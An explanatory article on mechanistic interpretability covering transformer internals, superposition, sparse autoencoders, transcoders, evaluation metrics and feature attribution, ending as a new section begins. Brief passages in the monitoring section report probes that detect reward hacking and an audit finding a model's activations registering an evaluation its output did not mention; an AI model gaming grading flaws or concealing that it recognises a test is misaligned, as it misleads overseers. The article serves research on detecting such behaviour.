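# Matching interpretability units to how a network computes

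## What a transformer computes and how its activity is split into units

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs by examining the network's internal numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. A large language model has billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces a new set of activations (the numbers it computes along the way) for every input. Nobody can follow all of these at once, so researchers begin by splitting the network into smaller parts, called *units*, that they can study separately. A unit may be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an attention head or a piece of a weight matrix.

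The network's architecture, the transformer, also divides its computation into a few operations that it repeats: comparing tokens, moving information between them, and passing vectors through simple nonlinear functions. These operations are called *computational primitives*, and researchers disagree about whether a good unit has to follow them.

### One token through one block

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. For example, a sensible continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" is "are". To predict it, the model needs information at the position of "cabinet" that an earlier word, "keys", was plural.

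The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of the two computes an update and adds it to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after block i as a running sum:

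r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token. Each layer also rescales the vector to a standard size before using it. The equations below leave out that rescaling and all constant offsets, as most of the literature does.

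Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel. At position i, here the position of "cabinet", a head multiplies the stream vector x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vector x_j at each position j up to and including i by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by a matrix W_O to return it to the size of the stream. In this way, a head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can add "the subject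 is plural" to the stream at "cabinet".

That makes four matrices per head, but they only ever act in pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply them together:

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. W_QK, the *QK circuit*, sets where the head attends, and W_OV, the *OV circuit*, sets what it copies from there. Both products are square matrices with the same dimension as the residual stream, but their rank is at most the width of the head, often 64 or 128, so each head works in a small subspace of the stream. Running a model in this form would take far more arithmetic than necessary, but the form is useful for analysis because it separates the choice of source from the content moved. If the weights A_ij are held fixed, everything else the head does is linear. The outputs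 of the heads are added together.

The MLP comes next, and it acts on each position separately. In its plain form it has two steps:

h = σ(W_in x)

m = W_out h

W_in expands the stream vector, typically to four times its length. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice in small research models is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out, the down-projection, brings the vector back to the size of the stream. A *neuron* is one entry of h, the vector of hidden activations before the down-projection. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and the neuron adds column j of W_out to the stream, scaled by its activation.

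Many current models use a gated version instead. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give it as

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is a smooth relative of ReLU. A neuron is still one entry of h, but it now depends on two readings of the stream, whose product it takes. (Without the Swish, only the product of two linear functions is left, and the layer is *bilinear*.)

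In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many small MLPs take the place of the single large one. A further map, the router, scores these experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. With E_i(x) for the output of expert i, the layer computes

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where g_i is positive for the selected experts and zero for all the others. Among the models that Herbst and colleagues examined, Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6 percent.

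### Which axes mean something

A vector of activations is a list of numbers. Whether it is reasonable to treat each number as a unit depends on what the architecture does to the vector.

ReLU shows why. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a *privileged basis*, meaning that something in the architecture makes these directions special and may make features more likely to line up with them. (A *feature*, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".) The hidden activations of an MLP have a privileged basis, so it makes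 sense to ask what a neuron responds to, though the answer may be messy.

The residual stream has no privileged basis. Layers read it and add to it only through matrices, so rotating the stream and building the opposite rotation into those matrices gives a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. Rotating queries and keys together also leaves their dot products unchanged, which is a good reason to study W_QK rather than its two factors. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work comparing neurons with other units often used the MLP's output after the down-projection as the baseline, where the axes are no longer privileged and the coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here.

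Trained models do have special coordinates in the residual stream, with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier dimensions out of 1,280. They rotated a trained model at random and the loss barely changed, so the finished network does not rely on those axes. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers do their arithmetic. The paper tentatively attributes the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which sets a separate step size for each coordinate.

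Singh (2026) provides later evidence for this in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, which trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their W_QK products were 56 percent apart in relative distance. So "no privileged basis" describes what the architecture can compute, and does not guarantee that a trained model's coordinates look random.

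### More features than dimensions

Although neurons have a preferred set of axes, most neurons do not stand for a single feature, which makes it harder to choose a unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, while one that responds to a single thing is *monosemantic*.

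The usual explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions or neurons, in overlapping directions. Suppose feature i has the value f_i on some input and its own direction w_i. The activation vector is then the sum

h = Σ_i f_i w_i

A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. If the features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs, interference is rare and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important.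 As the features became sparser, it began to store the others too, in overlapping directions.

One dimension can hold two features if they point in opposite directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become sparser, while a linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

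Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than people often assume, because they can arise without it. Features at right angles to one another produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which there is a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. They had hoped to train models without polysemantic neurons, and this result was part of why they gave that up and turned to extracting features from ordinary models after training.

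### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool for this was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a wide, sparsely active network trained to reconstruct an activation vector from itself. It approximates the vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. The activations come from an encoder with one matrix and a ReLU:

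f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + b_e)_i

Training adjusts all of these to make the squared reconstruction error small. It also adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

A made-up example with four numbers shows the mechanics. Take x = (3.1, 10, 0.1, 7.9), set b to zero, and suppose the SAE has six features, of which two are active:

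- feature 2, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and activation 5, contributes (3, 4, 0, 0)
- feature 5, with direction (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) and activation 10, contributes (0, 6, 0, 8)

The reconstruction is (3, 10, 0, 8), which differs from x by at most 0.1 in any coordinate. If the four numbers are neuron activations, the second neuron is polysemantic, since 4 of its 10 units of activation come from one feature and 6 from the other. The two directions also overlap, so projecting the reconstruction onto the direction of feature 2 gives 9.8 instead of 5. The extra 4.8 is interference from feature 5. The encoder therefore needs its own weights and cannot just reuse the directions d_i.

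"Feature" can now mean either something the network represents or a direction that an SAE has learned. The second is only an estimate of the first. That estimate deserves some suspicion because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

The SAE's training objective imposes a further limit. The vector x is both the input and the target, so training uses no information about the operation that produced x or the one that takes it as input next. If the following MLP were replaced with a completely different one and the activation vectors stayed the same, the SAE would be the same too. Bricken and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, because they could use a feature's effects on the model's output as an independent check. But it also means that an SAE can describe a vector well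 and still break it down differently from the way that is relevant to the next layer's computation.

### Four ways for a unit to match

Some researchers think directions found in activation vectors are not enough to explain what a network does, and that the units should follow the network's own operations. They call this "matching" units to the computation, a term with at least four meanings.

A unit can match the network's computation in *place* if it describes the vector a primitive acts on. An SAE trained on an MLP's hidden activations matches the neurons in place, but it has no information about what the down-projection does with them. A set of units can match a layer's *input-output function* if it predicts the layer's output from its input, which is what a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, is trained to do. The set can match in *functional form* if it computes the output with the same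 kind of expression as the network, for instance by multiplying two readings of the stream where the network does. It can also match in *parameters* if the units are pieces of the network's actual weights. Neurons and heads are such pieces automatically, and parameter decomposition looks for other ways to split the weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals.

Even very simple computations can have the same input-output function but differ in form or parameters. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a number z as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The expression √(z²) has the same function but a different form. The expression 2 · ReLU(z/2) + ReLU(−z) has the same function and form but different parameters. All three give the same output for every input, so a researcher cannot determine which one the network uses by comparing inputs with outputs.

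## Why a unit that describes activations may miss the computation

An SAE has even less information than that researcher, because it is trained only on the vectors at one place in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this as one of the method's limits. An SAE splits up the vectors that go into and come out of a mechanism, not the weights and nonlinearities that make up the mechanism. Some critics go further and argue that any method restricted to activations will tend to find the wrong units.

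### The argument against using activations alone

The argument has three premises:

1. Activations carry the structure of the data. Every activation vector is a function of the input text, so regularities in the text reappear in the vectors.
2. The network uses only some of that structure. A finite network cannot learn to exploit every regularity in its data, and the ones it ignores can still be present in its activations.
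3. A method that has only the activations chooses its units by some property of the vectors, such as how sparsely they can be described. This property stays the same whichever part of the structure the later layers use.

Critics therefore separate *features of the activations*, which give a short description of the activation vectors, from *features of the model*, which make the network's computation simple to describe, with few connections between one layer's features and the next. They conclude that no method can distinguish the two using only activations.

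For example, suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and every point (x, y) in the data lies on a spiral. An SAE with enough features would assign each feature to a short stretch of the spiral, because this describes the points sparsely. But the network adds x and y the same way wherever the point lies, so the spiral is a property of the data and plays no part in the computation.

A network's own arithmetic can also produce structure that it never uses. Consider three neurons that compute ReLU(z), ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(z − 2). The sum

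h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

equals z² when z is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At z = 3, for instance, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If the next layer uses only this sum, one direction in the three-dimensional space matters and the rest is scaffolding. The activations alone don't reveal which direction that is. The first neuron varies most over this range, yet it has the smallest weight in the sum.

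Here a researcher could look up the weights 1, 2 and 2 in the down-projection. This doesn't work when many such computations share neurons. Suppose a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The functions then occupy overlapping subspaces, and an SAE may return many directions that look related to some function without finding the ones the next layer reads.

### Three colours and three shapes

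The third premise is easiest to see in a case where two sets of units describe the same vectors perfectly. Suppose each input shows one object, which is red, green or blue and is also a square, a circle or a triangle. The activation vector is

x = c + s

where c is one of three colour directions and s is one of three shape directions. All six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.

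One possible dictionary has six features, one for each of the three colours and three shapes. Each input activates two of them, each with activation 1. Another dictionary has nine features, one for each colour-shape pair, with directions (c + s)/√2. Each input activates only one of these, with activation √2.

Now suppose the next layer has six neurons, each of which reads a single colour or shape. The dictionaries compare as follows:

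| | Six factors | Nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Connections to the next layer | 6 | 18 |

Using one feature for each colour-shape pair lowers both L0, the average number of units active at one token position, and the L1 penalty used in training. An SAE with room for nine features would therefore learn the pairs. But the neuron that reads "red" would then receive input from three features (red square, red circle and red triangle) when one would be enough. The nine features give the right values but hide the fact that the network handles colour and shape separately.

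Suppose also that green triangles never occur in the SAE's training data. The SAE then learns a feature for each of the other eight pairs but none for green triangles. The network would still handle a green triangle, because it reads "green" and "triangle" separately.

If the next layer instead had one neuron for each pair, the nine-feature dictionary would be the better description, even though the vectors, and therefore the SAE, would be the same.

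SAEs don't always learn combinations. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 10,000 pairs, so a dictionary with room for 1,000 features can't hold every pair and may learn the 200 individual colours and shapes instead. It would then do so because of the dictionary size the researcher chose, which is unrelated to how the network reads the vector.

There is some evidence from real models that an SAE's training data affects which units it finds. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text have them. This doesn't show that either set of units is wrong, because the pretraining text may contain too few refusals.

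### Replies to the argument

Even proponents accept that the argument is suggestive but not a proof. The spiral, the squaring circuit and the coloured shapes are all invented examples, and nobody has shown how much of a real language model resembles them.

One reply is that some of these problems concern how a method splits features and don't show that the features are unreal. The "red square" feature is active exactly when the network represents a red square, and a researcher can find the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of the three red features. Critics answer that this defence would also justify using individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. Every feature direction is a combination of neurons, and the purpose of a decomposition is to find the combinations the network uses. The critics have a fair point about what a decomposition should achieve, but regrouping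 nine features with clear meanings is much less work than interpreting thousands of polysemantic neurons.

Another reply is that experiments can separate the features a network uses from those it ignores. A researcher can change a feature's activation and check whether the output changes as expected. Some methods also take effects on the output into account during training, for instance by penalising an SAE when its reconstruction changes the network's final output. Critics count this as a concession because such methods use more than the activations at one place in the network, though the two sides mostly agree about what to do.

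Looking at more than one place in the network may still not be enough to capture the computation. Suppose an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the spiral. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, could assign one feature to each stretch of the spiral and use that feature to predict the rotated stretch.

Studying the weights directly has its own ambiguity. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each axis, but any other pair of perpendicular directions also gives two pieces with the same sum. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the network uses. It therefore favours pieces that each read from or write to a small set of activation features. Weights also have no meaning without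 data. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

Activations and weights each leave something undetermined, and connecting features through the weights is difficult even when the features are right. Suppose feature 1 has no connection to a later neuron, feature 2 has a connection of strength 1, and their directions overlap by 0.2. Multiplying feature 1's direction by the weights gives an apparent connection of 0.2, which is interference that comes entirely from the overlap with feature 2. Shi and colleagues describe this problem in the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues had studied. For one feature in that model, some interference was as large as some intended connections, so discarding the small connections would not separate the two.

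### When describing the representation is enough

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to model *representation*, which means finding out what information a vector contains. For this aim, Olah considers any set of features valid if the features are monosemantic and explain the activations. The computation may look complicated in terms of these features, but they still describe the vector's contents accurately.

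To model *computation*, researchers replace part of a network with units that are supposed to do the same job. These units can be monosemantic and have a small error on ordinary inputs, yet reach the output by different steps, so they may behave differently on unusual inputs. Such units lack *mechanistic faithfulness*, which requires a description to produce the network's outputs by the same steps as the network. Olah demonstrated the problem with a transcoder for a network that computes absolute values. The transcoder memorised a repeated input, although the network gave that input no special treatment. Olah presents this in an informal note and asks readers to place low confidence in it. He also points out that transcoders can diverge from the network only to a limited extent, because each one has to match the true residual stream after a single nonlinear step.

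Olah treats simplicity and faithfulness as separate concerns. In the coloured shapes example, splitting "red" into three features mainly makes the description longer. The description becomes less faithful when someone uses the eight learned pairs to predict what the network will do with a green triangle.

For monitoring, generic activation units have the advantage. Someone who wants to know whether a model has noticed that it is being tested does not need to know how it reached that conclusion. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The company built probes, small classifiers that read activations, to detect reward hacking in real time.

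Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not use fixed directions. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. The method does not follow the network's attention scores or neurons. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the team still used the descriptions to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked these cases with independent methods.

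Units taken from the network's own operations are not necessarily better detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected MLP neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The interpretability teams at two large AI companies have moved towards practical uses of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The Anthropic team's main goal had been to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how these interact.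 It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Lindsey also wants to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. A description of what the model represents may not be enough for this, because an investigator needs to know which representations influenced the behaviour.

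The first two premises of the argument also apply to monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and may miss the variables that cause the behaviour. If a probe relies on a pattern in its training examples that the model doesn't use, the probe can fail when that pattern disappears.

Some tools for reading representations do use information about the computation. The *Jacobian* of one or more layers at a given input is the matrix of how much each output changes with each component of that input. Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which researchers use to read concepts from activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead fitted separate Jacobians to clusters of similar activations and discarded the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably revealed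 the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning.

### Comparing vectors and predictions

Researchers use six main tests to judge how well a set of units describes a network. The simplest is reconstruction, usually measured as the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the true vector, ŷ is the reconstruction, ȳ is the average vector, and E denotes an average over inputs. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and always guessing the average gives an FVU of 1. For an SAE, y is the activation vector itself, so FVU measures how closely the SAE reproduces its own input. A transcoder is instead compared with the layer's output, so its FVU measures how well it matches the layer's input-output function.

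FVU depends on the size of errors, not on how they affect the network's output. If a direction with 1 percent of the variance determines which of two answers the network gives, units that miss it completely can still have an FVU of 0.01. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes have a perfect FVU of 0.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the units reflect anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE had similar reconstruction scores and similar scores on a test of whether a language model could use a short description of a feature to recognise the tokens that activate it.

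The features did differ in other ways. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few. So SAEs may well find learned structure in trained models, but these scores do not establish that they do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in other methods, including causal ones. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

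Replacement tests measure the consequences that FVU leaves out. The researcher puts the reconstruction back into the network and lets the remaining layers run. The result is a *replacement model*, the original network with some parts swapped for more interpretable approximations. One way to compare the two is the *KL divergence* between their next-token probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

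where p(t) is the original model's probability for token t and q(t) is the replacement's. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. Identical predictions give 0.

Other researchers compare the prediction loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In the same example, if the second token came next, the replacement would have a lower loss than the original, even though its predictions differed from the original's. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether a replacement behaves like the original.

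The way researchers scale loss scores can also make them look better than they are. Heap and colleagues divide the increase in loss from the reconstruction by the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, and zeros raise it to 10. The ratio is then 0.05, which is small only because zeros raise the loss so much. Sharkey and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from 2024. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

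A replacement can pass this test and still use different steps from the original. An average over ordinary text is also weak evidence about rare inputs, where two mechanisms that usually give the same output may differ.

### Comparing slopes and removing units

Jacobian agreement checks how the output responds to small changes in the input. The usual measure is the squared difference between the two Jacobians, added up over all their entries and averaged over inputs:

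E‖J_layer(x) − J_units(x)‖²

Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of compute. Olah points out that multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant factor, with much less compute.

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at a given input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. It therefore contains information about the parameters, but it does not change when someone reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. This is an advantage, because these changes do not affect the computation. Testing a unit against the Jacobian can expose one that has memorised the right output for a single input, because its output will usually change in the wrong way when that input changes slightly.

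However, two different formulas for the same function have the same Jacobians. For example, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and √(z²) both equal |z|, so their Jacobians match everywhere except at zero, where neither has one. Matching Jacobians are therefore stronger evidence about the input-output function than about the formula used to compute it.

Olah describes two further problems with rewarding Jacobian agreement in training. First, units can acquire large weights and very negative offsets, which produce the required slopes while the units are barely active. Second, exact agreement may be undesirable when features are in superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian may have one large component for the feature and nine small side effects, which a good description would leave out.

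Ablation tests whether the network depends on a unit. The researcher removes the unit's contribution from an activation vector, for example by replacing x with x − f_i d_i, and runs the rest of the network. If the unit's description is right, the output should change as predicted.

Removing a unit can have a large effect even if it is the wrong unit. With the coloured shapes, removing "red square" from a red square leaves the zero vector, so the colour neuron and the shape neuron both stop responding. This proves that the network uses something in that direction, but removing both "red" and "square" as separate units would have the same result. Removing "red" alone and finding that the shape neuron still responds would be more informative.

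Removing units one at a time can also make necessary units seem unnecessary. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect. Testing combinations helps, but 100 units have about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to test them all. Adversarial methods for splitting weights search for the most damaging combinations, but Shi and colleagues report that a decomposition trained this way still only partly meets the requirement that any combination can be removed.

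### Comparing units with other units

If the network determines its units, a method should find the same ones each time. To check this, researchers run the method twice on the network with different random starting values, or seeds, match each unit from one run to the most similar unit in the other, and measure how well they agree. Heap and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

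If runs with different seeds find different units, the method's answer depends partly on chance. Some of those units may still be correct, since one run may have split "red" into three features where another kept it whole. Runs can also agree on units that the network doesn't use. For example, the sparsity penalty would favour the nine coloured shapes with every seed, even if the next layer read colour and shape separately.

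The remaining test uses networks or data whose correct units the researcher already knows. A common score is the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any learned direction, averaged over the true directions. Heap and colleagues used this score on artificial data and found that SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was in a suitable range.

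This test detects the error in the coloured-shapes example, because each of the six true directions has a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest of the nine pairs. But a dictionary with all fifteen directions would score a perfect 1, since the average does not penalise extra features. Heap and colleagues compared the SAE's features with the features that generated the data, so a high score showed that the SAE had recovered structure in the data. Testing whether a method finds the units of a computation instead requires a network whose mechanism is known, and so far such networks are mostly small and much simpler than a language model.

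## Transcoders and sparse autoencoders on MLP layers

One way to bring a layer's computation into training is to use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. An SAE trained on the same output reconstructs it from itself. Transcoders first appeared under names such as "MLP stretchers", and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) first tested them in detail in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder that predicts the MLP's output well may not follow the MLP's steps.

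### Predicting a layer's output

At each token, a transcoder takes the vector x that the MLP reads and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e_i (row i of W_enc) determines how strongly an input activates feature i. The decoder vector d_i (column i of W_dec) is scaled by that activation and added to the output. A transcoder has the same form as a ReLU MLP, with far more hidden units than the original and far fewer of them active at once.

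Writing y for the MLP's true output, the training objectives are

transcoder: ‖y − ŷ(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

SAE: ‖y − ŷ(y)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(y)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Many recent versions drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so that the researcher chooses L0 directly.

If we shuffled the MLP's inputs in the training data so that they no longer matched their outputs, the SAE would be the same, because its training never uses the inputs. The transcoder could learn only the average output.

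Training a transcoder also differs from training an SAE in how the encoder is initialized. An SAE's inputs and outputs lie in the same space, so researchers often initialize its encoder as the transpose of its decoder. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, doesn't do this for transcoders because their inputs and outputs lie in different spaces.

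### Why attribution splits into two factors

Researchers want transcoders mainly for tracing causes. When a feature is active on some text, they want to know which earlier features activated it and how much each contributed. Each contribution is called the *attribution* from the earlier feature to the later one.

Take feature i in one layer's transcoder and feature j in a later layer's. Feature i adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. The stream is a running sum, so this term is still there, unchanged, when the later MLP reads it. Feature j takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e_j and adds a constant, which gives its *pre-activation*, the value before the ReLU. The direct contribution of feature i to that value is therefore

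z_i · (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i varies with the text, but the product d_i · e_j depends only on the two transcoders' weights, so a researcher can compute it once and use it for every text. If the product is 0.4, feature i contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.2 when its activation is 0.5.

SAEs don't allow this split when the path runs through an MLP. Suppose there is one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output. The effect of input feature i on output feature j is the derivative

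∂h_j/∂f_i = e_jᵀ W_out D(x) W_in d_i

where h_j is the pre-activation of feature j, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity at the current input. For ReLU neurons the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Which neurons are active depends on everything else in x, so the connection between the two features changes from one text to the next.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Let u and v be the activations of two input features, and suppose an output feature receives

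ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + v − 1)

At u = 0.5 and v = 0, the second neuron is off, and a small increase in u raises the total by the same amount. At u = 0.5 and v = 1, both neurons are on and their slopes cancel, so a small change in u doesn't change the total. Because the effect of u depends on v, no single number describes the connection from u to the output feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which an experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. The experiment would not show whether English surnames do the same, or whether Polish surnames have no effect on some other texts. Averaging over many texts gives a general answer, but the average no longer describes any particular text.

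A transcoder moves the nonlinearity inside its features rather than removing it. In the example with u and v, a transcoder could have one feature for each neuron, and the interaction between u and v would determine the second feature's activation. The connections from one feature to the next are linear because every nonlinear step happens within a feature.

Shi and colleagues point out that the formula supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to. The fixed product is a property of the transcoders, and of the network only as far as the transcoders approximate the MLPs well. It gives a contribution to the later feature's pre-activation, and that contribution may be too small to activate the feature. It also leaves out attention and the rescaling at each layer. A large product has no effect if the two features never occur in the same text.

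Attention adds one more factor. If a head at position t gives the weight A_ts to an earlier position s, the contribution of feature i at s to feature j at t through that head is

z_i(s) · A_ts · (e_jᵀ W_OV d_i)

The last factor is again fixed, but the attention weight depends on the text. The formula uses that weight as a given value, so it doesn't show why the head attended there.

Researchers can use the same idea to find which tokens would activate the feature directly, by taking the dot product of e_j with the starting vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments of Eastern European surnames, such as "kowski", "chenko" and endings similar to "owicz".

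To test how much these connections reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features respond to without looking at any text that activates them. One feature in the ninth layer drew on earlier features for semicolons at the current position, and for years, surnames and an opening bracket at previous positions. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a good result because the guess could easily have been wrong, but they describe only a few such cases and acknowledge that a more systematic test would be stronger.

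They also studied how the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A few transcoder features in one layer recovered most of the model's performance. These features respond to years in a certain range and raise the probability of the years that follow. Adding more features didn't always help, and performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps SAEs, training one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and adds a term to the objective that favours sparse connections between the two. Each output feature can then be traced to the few input features it was computed from. Transcoder features don't provide this, because the encoder reads the whole input vector. They show only that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept.

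### Building an attribution graph

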